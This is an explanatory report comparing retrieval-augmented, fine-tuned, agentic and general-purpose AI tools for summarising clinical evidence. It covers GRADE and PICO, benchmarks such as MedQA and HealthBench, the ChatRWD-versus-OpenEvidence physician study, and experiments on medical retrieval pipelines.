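# Retrieval-augmented generation versus fine-tuned models for summarising clinical evidence: accuracy and patient safety

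## What do doctors ask of AI evidence tools, and how are the tools built?

AI evidence tools are programs that answer a clinician's question with a short written summary of medical research. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of text. The tools differ mainly in where their medical knowledge comes from. Some look up documents for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Others use a model with extra training on medical text (fine-tuning), run several rounds of searching and checking (agentic systems), or rely on what a general-purpose model learned in its ordinary training. Researchers disagree about which design gives the most accurate and safest summaries, partly because they measure different things.

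The best evidence on what doctors ask comes from OpenEvidence, an American product for clinicians. Researchers used a language model to classify the questions that about 950,000 US practitioners asked OpenEvidence over two and a half years. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. A French-language digest of the same research, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that treatment questions alone made up 33.1%, and that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or examination questions instead.

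### Evidence-based medicine, with one question worked through

Evidence-based medicine means making decisions about individual patients from the best current research. The physician David Sackett gave it its usual definition. According to *Exploring the impact of providing evidence-based medicine training to service users*, he based it on the clinician's expertise, the best available evidence, and the patient's situation, rights and preferences. Shah and Sachdev (2007), in *Evidence-based medicine*, describe a routine in which the clinician frames the question properly, searches the right literature, judges whether the studies are valid and how large their effects are, and then asks whether the results apply to the patient.

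A doctor might ask how to treat a patient who has had a stroke with no obvious cause and has a patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the heart's upper chambers. A clot can cross that opening and travel to the brain. The cardiologist could close the opening with a device, or the patient could take drugs that hinder clotting.

The first step is to phrase the question so that a search can answer it. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, recommends the PICO structure: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Here the population is people with this opening and an unexplained stroke, the intervention is device closure, the comparison is drug therapy, and the outcome is another stroke. Changing any of these changes which studies count. For instance, a trial of the same device in people with migraine would not count here, because the population is different.

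A systematic review then finds, appraises and combines all the research on that question by a stated method. This takes 67 weeks on average, according to a figure cited in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* Its authors, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), built a test called MedEvidence from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit whose volunteers produce such reviews. The stroke question is one of the test's 284 questions. The Cochrane review that covers it dates from 2015 and drew on three studies, and the answer in the test is "no difference" between device closure and drugs.

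That answer needs care because the MedEvidence annotators used the label "no difference" both where reviewers had reported no difference and where they had reported no *significant* difference. The second finding is weaker, since trials that are too small can miss a real benefit. The answer also dates from 2015, and trials from 2017 onward reported fewer repeat strokes after closure in selected patients. A tool that repeats it today would mislead the doctor, even though the source is respectable.

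Reviewers also rate how certain a body of evidence is, usually with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. In *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons. The studies may have flaws that bias their results, the estimate may be imprecise, the results may disagree with one another, the patients or treatments may not match the question, or unfavourable results may have stayed unpublished.

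The certainty rating determines how a finding is worded, so a summary that drops the word "may" changes the finding. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, sets out the convention: a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty, while at very low certainty the effect is "very uncertain".

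How certain the evidence is for an effect is separate from how large the effect is. Polzak and colleagues reproduce a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines in which two doses of Shanchol cut cholera cases by 37% at one year, with high certainty, and by 64% at two years, with only moderate certainty.

The doctor with the stroke patient needs a summary that draws on the right studies, including the later trials, and reports their numbers and outcomes faithfully. It must also give a large randomised trial more weight than a handful of case reports. OpenEvidence has tried to automate some of this weighing. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that applies the GRADE framework to medical literature in real time. However, GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together, so a grade for a single source would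 measure something different from a standard GRADE rating.

The summary must also make clear when evidence is lacking. Polzak and colleagues use "insufficient data" when no study had tested the treatments on the outcome in question, or none had enough data to analyse, and "uncertain effect" when reviewers ran the analysis but could not reach a firm conclusion. Neither finding means that two treatments work equally well.

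Last, the summary has to fit the patient. The closure trials mostly enrolled people aged 60 or younger, so their results apply poorly to an 80-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, which is a common cause of stroke. A tool can account for this only if the doctor's question includes the patient's age and heart rhythm or the tool prompts for them.

### Four designs

A general-purpose model is a large language model sold for all uses, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It has no special medical training and no medical document store. Its medical knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and these contain nothing about later trials until the maker trains a new version. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, cite an evaluation in which six leading models performed consistently poorly on questions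 about newly approved drugs. The model's claims are also hard to trace, because if a user asks for references and the model cannot search, it generates them from its weights, and some may be wrong or may not exist.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a corpus, the collection of documents that the system searches. For each question, the system finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. Because much of the knowledge is stored outside the model, whoever runs the system can add a new trial or withdraw an old guideline without retraining. The answer can also link each claim to a passage that the reader can open. However, a sentence in the answer may still come from the model's weights and not from any retrieved passage, even when a citation follows it.

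Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on chosen examples, changing its weights or adding small trainable parts, to customise it for medicine in general or for one medical task. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026), a comparison from the Mayo Clinic, states that fine-tuning can considerably improve performance on a narrow task, but that it needs labelled data and computing power and can partly overwrite what the model knew before. Adding new evidence requires further training. As with a general-purpose model, readers can't trace a claim to its source, because the added knowledge is stored in weights.

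In an agentic system, the model plans and carries out several steps before it answers. For the stroke question, it might find the 2015 review, search for later trials, run a short program to pool the results and check its draft against the papers. It draws on both its weights and the sources it can reach, so it is as current as those sources. A reader can in principle trace more of the work than with a single retrieval step, because a log can record the searches and calculations as well as the final references. The reader also has more to check, and an early mistake, such as a missed trial, can affect every later step.

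### Products mix the designs

Products combine these methods, and companies seldom publish how. For example, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a retrieval-augmented tool. In a funding announcement in January 2026, the company described a central "conductor" AI that routes each question to the most relevant of several sub-specialist models. By September the product had three speeds, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Osler answers in under five seconds, Sackett runs more rounds of searching and takes about 30 seconds, and Snow spends about five minutes on a full report. If OpenEvidence does well in a test, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the result is due to the corpus, the specialist models or the repeated searching.

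General-purpose models have also become harder to classify, because they now often search the web before they answer. Polzak and colleagues list the Deep Research products of OpenAI and Google among the tools already available for reviewing evidence. A study that compares "a general model" with "a retrieval tool" may therefore be comparing two systems that both retrieve, one from the open web and the other from a selected medical corpus. It tests retrieval against no retrieval only if the researchers switched web search off, and in that case they tested a setup that many doctors no longer use.

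### Three kinds of accuracy

"Accuracy" in this literature can mean that a system picks the right answers in an exam, that its statements match its sources, or that its answers help a clinician. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

MedQA is the standard examination test. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical licensing examinations and mock tests. The English part has 12,723 four-option questions in the style of the US exam, with 1,273 set aside for testing. A typical question describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, white cells in the urine and a negative culture, and asks for the most likely cause (chlamydia). MedQA was originally a kind of open-book exam. Jin and colleagues supplied 18 textbooks for systems to search, and the best method at the time scored 36.7%.

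Models have since reached near-perfect scores on MedQA. TechTarget reports that Darwin, a research model from OpenEvidence, correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions in the company's evaluation, while three general-purpose models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. If all four faced the same questions, Darwin got only two to six more right than the others, which is far too small a difference to choose a tool by. MedQA also doesn't test most of what the stroke question demands, because each MedQA question supplies the relevant facts and has a right option, and "the evidence is too weak to say" is not normally among the options.

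Testing faithfulness to sources is different because someone has to compare the answer with the documents behind it. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge, in separate stages, whether the retrieved passages were relevant, whether the model had used the relevant ones, and whether the final statements were true and complete. Separating the stages is useful because a statement can be faithful to its source but false, like the 2015 stroke conclusion, or true but with a citation that does not support it. Confirming that a reference is real therefore shows little by itself. Lotan and colleagues examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the papers supported the tool's claims.

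The most common stand-in for usefulness is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with members of the public and some with clinicians, and 48,562 scoring criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria. A language model acting as grader (an "LLM judge") decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible. The criteria cover communication and instruction-following as well as medical accuracy, so the overall score does not measure any one of them separately.

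*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench's rubric criteria have no formal link to the medical evidence hierarchy. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it may matter less in practice than it sounds. *Position* (2026) checked the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, against clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 criteria (about 89%) and contradicted 28. A language model did much of the checking, with manual verification, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%.

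*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) found a different weakness in HealthBench Professional. The study's main automated judge classified 29.6% of the benchmark's criteria as combining several requirements. Splitting these criteria and regrading the same answers changed scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 percentage points, but did not change the ranking of the six models.

No clinician acts on an answer in HealthBench, so even a perfect rubric would measure usefulness only indirectly. OpenEvidence acknowledged the same limit in its own benchmark results. In the blog post that TechTarget quotes, the company wrote that an answer is good "if it helps a physician make a better decision", which cannot be measured by testing a model alone. A closer test is to have physicians grade answers to questions that doctors really asked. One research team used such questions alongside MedQA and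 HealthBench. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre and was not involved in the work, told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that the real questions were the most compelling part.

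## What did an early head-to-head test on doctors' questions find?

In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), Low, Jackson and colleagues put 50 clinical questions to five AI systems and had nine physicians grade the answers. Three of the systems were general-purpose models (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The other two were specialised tools: OpenEvidence, which retrieves published papers, and ChatRWD, an agentic system that runs a new study on patient records. Both specialised tools did far better than the general-purpose models, and ChatRWD came first. The journal version, *Answering real-world clinical questions* (2025), has the same main figures.

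All three general-purpose models are now several generations old, and the lead authors worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD. The study is still useful, mainly because its data show how much the choice of questions can affect a ranking.

### Evidence made on demand

A retrieval tool can only summarise existing studies, and doctors often treat patients whom no study covers. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019), in *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, proposed a consultation service for such cases, in which medical and informatics experts would search health records for similar patients and report what happened to them. Atropos grew out of Green Button, a Stanford project of this kind. Atropos's chief executive, Brigham Hyde, gives an example in Fierce Healthcare's *Atropos Health launches agentic AI for clinical evidence at Stanford Health Care* of a doctor choosing between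 metformin and a GLP-1 drug for diabetic patients who also have liver disease. Hyde says that OpenEvidence would cite a study comparing the two drugs and note that none covers liver disease, whereas Atropos would run the missing study in about 20 seconds.

ChatRWD automates most of the experts' work. One of the 50 test questions asked whether women under 35 with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, have different rates of hospital admission over a year on adalimumab than on infliximab. ChatRWD handles a question like this in four steps:

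1. A language model converts the question into PICO form, with adalimumab as the intervention and infliximab as the comparison, and classifies the type of study needed.
2. The system searches a library of "phenotypes", which are definitions of patient groups written in medical codes. A phenotype for ulcerative colitis lists the diagnosis codes that count as having the disease.
3. The system generates database code that picks out the matching patients, and a separate statistics platform compares the two groups. In the test, the records covered 63 million patients in the United States.
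4. The system summarises the results in words.

The user can correct the PICO elements and the phenotypes before the study runs. The statistics platform does the calculations, so the language model has little opportunity to make up a result, but it can still select the wrong patients for a correct calculation.

### The results

The nine physicians judged whether each answer addressed the question and whether reasonable evidence supported it. An answer reached the top category if at least five of them said yes to both. The physicians also judged whether each answer was "actionable", meaning good enough to justify or change their practice.

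| Share of the 50 questions | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and evidence-based | 10% | 10% | 2% | 24% | 58% |
| At least partly relevant and partly evidence-based | 40% | 22% | 26% | 86% | 86% |
| Actionable | 4% | 4% | 2% | 30% | 44% |
| No answer | 42% | 22% | 36% | 14% | 6% |

The two specialised tools, ChatRWD and OpenEvidence, tie in the second row, which combines the top two categories. They also tied on evidence quality, with graders rating 37 answers from each as fully evidence-based. The gap in the first row comes almost entirely from relevance. Graders rated 35 of ChatRWD's answers as fully relevant, compared with 12 of OpenEvidence's.

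An answer had to match the question exactly to count as fully relevant. OpenEvidence could meet this criterion only if someone had published the exact comparison. ChatRWD had a large advantage because it builds its study from the question. A doctor may still find an inexact match useful, and the graders rated 15 of OpenEvidence's answers actionable, although only 12 were in the top relevance category. ChatRWD had fewer actionable answers (22) than answers in the top category (29).

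The general-purpose models failed for two main reasons. One was that they often gave no answer, partly because the researchers had told them to reply "I do not know the answer" when they did not know. Declining is sensible for a model with no sources, but it earned no credit in this test.

The researchers also could not find 25.5% of ChatGPT's citations, 46.0% of Claude's or 47.2% of Gemini's, even after searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and trying any links supplied. Invented references are also a safety problem. The prompt included a request for full references with links, although the models were answering from memory.

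All of OpenEvidence's citations led to real studies, but that check did not cover how it used them. One grader wrote that OpenEvidence "sometimes used incorrect data and drew inappropriate conclusions". Another found that ChatGPT and Claude were good at identifying older landmark trials, while OpenEvidence mostly cited reviews and meta-analyses.

### Novel questions and the headline result

Three reviewers searched the literature for each question and labelled it "novel" if they found no obvious match for its combination of disease, treatment, comparison and outcome. They labelled 23 questions novel and 27 as having existing literature. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

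| Number of questions | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (23): relevant and evidence-based | 2 | 15 |
| Novel (23): actionable | 2 | 12 |
| Existing literature (27): relevant and evidence-based | 10 | 14 |
| Existing literature (27): actionable | 13 | 10 |

Most of ChatRWD's lead came from the novel questions. On questions with existing literature, its lead in relevant and evidence-based answers was only four questions, and OpenEvidence gave more actionable answers.

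The overall score for each tool is therefore a weighted average that depends on the share of novel questions. If that share is *n*, the actionable rates are:

- OpenEvidence: 0.087*n* + 0.481(1 − *n*)
- ChatRWD: 0.522*n* + 0.370(1 − *n*)

In the study, 46% of the questions were novel, and OpenEvidence scored 30% to ChatRWD's 44%. If only 10% had been novel, OpenEvidence would have led by about 44% to 39%. The two would tie if roughly 20% were novel, but this figure is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of three questions among the 27 that were not novel. On the stricter measure, which requires answers to be both relevant and evidence-based, ChatRWD leads whatever the share of novel questions, but its lead falls from 34 percentage points to 15 if none are novel.

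Low and colleagues suggest that about half may be a lower bound for the share of doctors' questions that are novel in practice, and cite research finding that in some specialties good evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily decisions. That research doesn't settle how many questions are novel, because the novelty label reflected only whether a matching study seemed to exist, and a decision can lack good evidence and still have a published study behind it.

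Some of the novel questions also look like ones few doctors would ask. One compares the effects of statins and niacin on length of hospital stay after gallbladder surgery. Another compares survival in lung cancer patients on osimertinib with survival in those on alectinib plus an immunotherapy. Osimertinib and alectinib target tumours with different genetic changes, so that study would largely compare two different diseases.

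*Introducing Answered with Evidence* (Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger test by Atropos, which used 2,972 questions that physicians and researchers had submitted to the company. System, a product that searches published literature, gave a directly supported answer to 44.6% of them. Alexandria, the company's library of its own patient-record studies, did so for 50.1%, and at least one of the two did so for 70.2%.

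These figures support the idea that the two kinds of evidence complement each other, but they probably overstate how often doctors in general need a new study. People who write to a company that runs new studies have often failed to find an answer elsewhere. The company also built Alexandria by answering earlier inquiries, so it may already have contained studies made to order for some of the test questions. A single LLM judge checked whether the retrieved text answered the question and whether the answer kept to that text, but not whether the underlying study was sound.

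### Where ChatRWD went wrong

The graders found that ChatRWD had set up the study wrongly in 21 of its 47 answers, and they considered nine of these errors major. Badly defined patient groups caused almost all of the errors. For example, the definition for a question about migraine drugs included antibiotics, and the definition for one about leg surgery included arm operations. Sometimes ChatRWD confused "and" with "or" in a combination of drugs. One grader reported that it typically missed time limits such as "in the last year".

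Errors like these are hard to spot from the summary alone. A sentence about "migraine medications" reads the same whether or not the group includes antibiotics, so the doctor would have to open the list of codes to find out. Shubietah, Abdelsayed and Ruzieh (2026), in *Electronic health records research*, describe a related weakness in quick record studies. Researchers who work from summary outputs instead of patient-level data have less control over when follow-up starts and which patients were taking a drug at the time.

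Even with the right patients, such a study can mislead because nobody assigned the treatments at random. If doctors tend to give infliximab to sicker patients, more of those patients will go into hospital regardless of the drug's effect. According to the graders' comments, ChatRWD used propensity matching, which compares patients who had a similar chance of receiving each treatment, based on their records. This can't correct for differences that aren't in the records. For the same reason, GRADE normally starts such evidence at low certainty.

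Careful record studies agree with randomised trials fairly often. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review of studies designed to imitate a trial, found 79% agreement by one measure and 69% by another. But it also cites Hemkens and colleagues, who analysed 16 comparisons in which the record study came out before the trial and found that the record studies markedly overestimated treatment effects.

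Schneider (2025) reports in *TRIALSCOPE* that an automated system from Microsoft Research and colleagues simulated nine lung cancer trials with published results and obtained statistically equivalent estimates in all nine. In an accompanying editorial, David Ouyang and Jeffrey Drazen pointed out that cancer has clear-cut diagnoses and outcomes, and that asthma or headache might be harder. Several of the 50 questions put to ChatRWD were about conditions of this harder kind, such as migraine.

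At least one grader, a physician, doubted they would ever change an important prescription based on ChatRWD's studies alone. For ChatRWD, this grader had interpreted the "actionable" question as asking whether one would *consider* changing practice. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect a lower bar than the study intended.

### How far to trust the comparison

The nine graders declared no conflicts of interest, but Atropos staff chose the questions, ran them through ChatRWD, helped design the grading rubric and trained the graders. The graders also knew which system had produced each answer, because the formats are easy to recognise. They agreed least about the two systems whose ranking is in dispute. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.46 for ChatRWD's response categories and 0.55 for OpenEvidence's, levels that Low and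 colleagues label "poor".

The choice of questions probably mattered more. Every question had to compare two active treatments in a way that a study of patient records could answer. The researchers excluded questions about dose, duration or route, and comparisons with no treatment. They also kept to patient groups already in ChatRWD's library. Badly defined groups were still its main weakness, so it would presumably do worse on unselected questions from doctors. The list also has smaller flaws, since two of the 50 questions are identical and one has no stated outcome.

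The rubric differed between systems. For OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models, full marks for evidence required every cited study to exist and be appropriate. ChatRWD cites no studies, so it could not lose marks in this way.

None of this explains the general-purpose models' missing references, which anyone could check against PubMed. But the rates are from 2024, so they are a poor guide to general-purpose models that search the web, as many now do. The gap between OpenEvidence and general-purpose models is out of date for the same reason, and *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no substantial difference in how often the systems suggested a correct or plausible diagnosis. In an April 2026 press release, Atropos Health still claimed that its system beat GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and other models by two to three times on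 evidence-based answers, but it did not state whether those models could search.

The effect of novelty should hold up better, because no search can find a study that nobody has done. A general-purpose model with web access would hit the same limit on the 23 novel questions as OpenEvidence did. ChatRWD got past that limit because it had access to patient records, which general-purpose models can now have too. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) linked models without medical fine-tuning, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to millions of hospital records. Their system repeated published studies of patient records in hours instead of months, although experts still supervised the design and interpretation.

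Atropos has moved towards combining the two kinds of evidence. According to Atropos Health's *Patient-matched evidence, delivered where decisions happen*, its current product searches published literature alongside the company's own studies, and clinical experts conduct and review any new study a user requests. The 2024 results favour this combination, because taking the better of OpenEvidence and ChatRWD on each question raised the share with an actionable answer to 60%, although a doctor would have to know which answer to trust.

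The study provides no direct evidence on retrieval versus fine-tuning, because none of the five entries was included to represent a fine-tuned model. It doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval either, since OpenEvidence may also have differed from the general-purpose models in its underlying model and instructions.

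## When does retrieval make medical answers more accurate, and when does it make them worse?

Retrieval makes medical answers more accurate when the search finds passages that contain the answer and the model could not have answered correctly without them. It can make answers worse when the search returns passages that are only loosely related to the question, because models often use them anyway. Researchers have reported both results, sometimes with the same models, so the documents and questions probably account for much of the difference.

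### How a retrieval pipeline works

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues published every step of a pipeline that searches one document, the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. It works like this:

1. Software splits the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighbouring passages overlap by 64 tokens, so that text near a cut keeps some of its context.
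2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector, and the system ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it.
4. A keyword search called BM25 produces a second ranking, based on the words that the question and each passage share. The system merges the two rankings.
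5. A slower model, the reranker, reads the question together with each of the top 20 passages and scores how well they match.
6. The five best passages go into the language model's input along with the question, and the model writes the answer.

The usual measure of closeness in step 3 is cosine similarity. For a question vector **q** and a passage vector **p**, it is:

cos(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

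The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only their direction affects the score. If **q** is (1, 2), a passage at (2, 3) scores 8 / (2.24 × 3.61), or about 0.99, and a passage at (3, 0) scores 3 / (2.24 × 3), or about 0.45. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more.

The formula measures how alike two texts are, not whether a passage is true, recent or based on good research. For the stroke question, the outdated 2015 review and a later trial of the same device would probably both score highly.

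Small design choices can determine whether retrieval helps. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) compared 40 set-ups on the MedQA test questions, with medical textbooks as the corpus. When they cut the textbooks into fixed lengths without regard to sections or sentences, the results were about the same as with no retrieval. On average, reranking raised accuracy by 1.35 percentage points and rewriting the question raised it by 0.9, while combining keyword and vector search lowered it by 1.85.

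In a German study (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*), keyword search found the right guideline passage for 82.0% of 384 questions, compared with 78.4% for the best embedding model. However, a language model had written the questions from those passages, so they probably shared more words with the text than a doctor's question would.

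### How to measure the search

Kim and colleagues, whose expert evaluation of retrieval is the most detailed so far, scored the search separately from the answer, using three measures for the top *k* passages. Suppose a correct answer needs four statements and the system retrieves five passages. One passage supports the first statement, another supports the first and second, and the other three support none.

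- Precision at 5 is the share of retrieved passages that support at least one essential statement. Here it is 2 out of 5, or 40%.
- Coverage at 5 is the share of essential statements that at least one passage supports. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.
- The miss rate at 5 applies to a set of questions. If the search finds no relevant passage for 3 questions out of 10, the miss rate is 30%.

Retrieving more passages can only raise coverage and lower the miss rate, but it usually lowers precision, so the model receives more irrelevant text.

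### A standard pipeline that did not help

Kim and colleagues wanted to test retrieval as medical researchers typically use it, so they surveyed 29 papers and copied the most common choices. Their corpus included 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks. They took 100 questions from real patients and 100 cases in the style of the US licensing exam, and retrieved 16 passages for each. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without the passages, which gave 800 answers. Eighteen experts then made 80,502 judgements.

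The largest loss occurred during the search. Only 22% of the passages retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 were. Together the passages covered 33% of the essential statements. For exam-style cases, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions, probably because a long case history contains many details that have little to do with the answer. The definition of relevance was strict, however, and an accurate passage on the right topic counted as irrelevant if it supported none of the essential statements.

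The models then selected poorly from the passages the search had found. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer. Its precision of 41% was about twice what random selection would have achieved, but it still left out half of the relevant passages. Llama had similar precision (43%) but left out nearly three-quarters of the relevant passages. Llama also gave references that matched no retrieved passage (38% of its total), and the researchers could not find most of these online.

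Finally, the answers themselves got slightly worse with retrieval. The share free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The accuracy of individual statements fell by less than two percentage points for both models, but an average answer contained about 20 statements, so a small rise in the error rate can put errors in many more answers. If 2% of statements are wrong, about a third of 20-statement answers will contain an error. The share of essential statements that the answers included also fell, by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.4 for GPT-4o.

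A six-percentage-point fall across 200 answers is a net change of only 12 answers, and the experts agreed moderately on what counted as factual (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results are stronger evidence that standard retrieval failed to help than that it does serious damage.

When the search found support for an essential statement and the model cited it, GPT-4o's completeness rose from 68.2% to 71.7% and Llama's from 50.5% to 56.9%. When the search found no support for a statement, Llama's completeness fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. Llama had often included these statements when it answered without retrieval, so the irrelevant passages seem to have caused it to omit them.

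Retrieval can cause errors when it returns text that doesn't fit the question. GPT-4o correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal until the search returned a passage with an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to that question. When asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that dose for other purposes. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant.

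### What filtering and rewriting recovered

Kim and colleagues then added two steps to the pipeline. The first filtered out irrelevant passages. GPT-4o did this poorly without extra training, so they fine-tuned Llama on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements. In the second step, the model drafted an answer with its reasoning, then searched with that draft instead of the original question. In a check on MedQA, searching with the draft raised the share of passages that the filter rated relevant from 13% to 32%.

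They tested the new pipeline on five multiple-choice exam sets. On MedQA, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 passages from the standard pipeline and 76.2% with both new steps. Llama's largest gain was 12 points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, but standard retrieval with 32 passages alone gave nine of those points. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on the hardest set, MedXpertQA. It gained nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

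These are the best results across several choices of *k*, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. They also measure exam accuracy, so they do not show that the new steps would reverse the losses in the experts' test. Searching with a draft answer is also risky because a wrong draft may lead the search to passages that seem to support it.

GPT-4o handled irrelevant passages much better than Llama-3.1-8B. When GPT-4o cited irrelevant passages, 95.2% of its statements were correct, compared with 97.1% when it cited relevant ones. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%. Stronger models may therefore be less affected by irrelevant passages, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Both models date from 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B was small even then.

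### Narrow, authoritative sources

Retrieval improved accuracy most clearly in studies that used a clinical guideline as the corpus and asked questions about that guideline. Vollmer and colleagues tested five models on 50 questions, with and without the oral cancer guideline. The search returned the right section among its top five passages 92% of the time. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 against a reference answer taken from the guideline. It also flagged hallucinations, which included claims that contradicted the reference answer. The researchers later added 25 questions.

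| Model | Accuracy, first 50 questions (without → with guideline) | Answers with a hallucination, first 50 | Accuracy, 25 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% | 3.28 → 4.52 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% | 3.80 → 5.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% | 3.32 → 4.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% | 3.68 → 4.92 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% | 4.08 → 4.72 |

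Each model was compared with itself, with and without retrieval, so differences between models cannot explain the gains. Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. In a further test, DeepSeek received the correct guideline section directly and scored 4.96 with no hallucinations, so a better search could still improve the results.

The size of the fall in hallucinations is less certain. Three surgeons also graded the answers, but even with the citations removed, they could tell which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on the LLM judge, which they had validated against the same surgeons. In an earlier round, the surgeons had flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline and in 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 that had it. Vollmer and colleagues treat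 the later figures as superseding these, but the large gap between the two sets suggests that the rate depends heavily on who grades the answers and how.

In a study by Vach and colleagues, blinded specialists graded answers to 85 questions about two German guidelines, on narrowed neck arteries and acute stroke. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, answered 20.0% correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it. Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models with retrieval, answered 70.6% correctly.

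Of the 50 wrong answers given with retrieval, the researchers traced 40 to the search. Some passages had surgery on the artery and stenting mixed up, and some of the guidelines' tables had become unreadable when the software extracted the text. Another eight errors came from misreading a suitable passage, such as getting the age limit wrong for an operation to relieve pressure on the brain.

In all these tests, the systems could consult the same guidelines used to mark their answers. The results show that a system can find and relay what a guideline recommends, which is useful to a doctor who wants to know that, but not that the recommendation is still the best one. The oral cancer guideline dates from March 2021, so a model that answered from newer evidence could have lost marks.

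In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Swedish medical exam questions from 52% to 66%. But the researchers had built the test, so they knew the questions and could supply documents to match. They caution that the result does not show that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use. Even with retrieval, Gemini scored well below OpenAI's o3, which reached 88% without it.

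A web search can also be limited to trusted sources. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They asked three versions of Perplexity, an AI search service, 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Each version first searched the open web and then only the websites of the academy and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

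The restriction raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version, Sonar, and from 80% to 88% and from 81% to 89% for the two stronger versions. OpenEvidence scored 82%. The share of outright wrong answers hardly changed for the stronger versions, so their gain came mainly from partly correct answers becoming correct.

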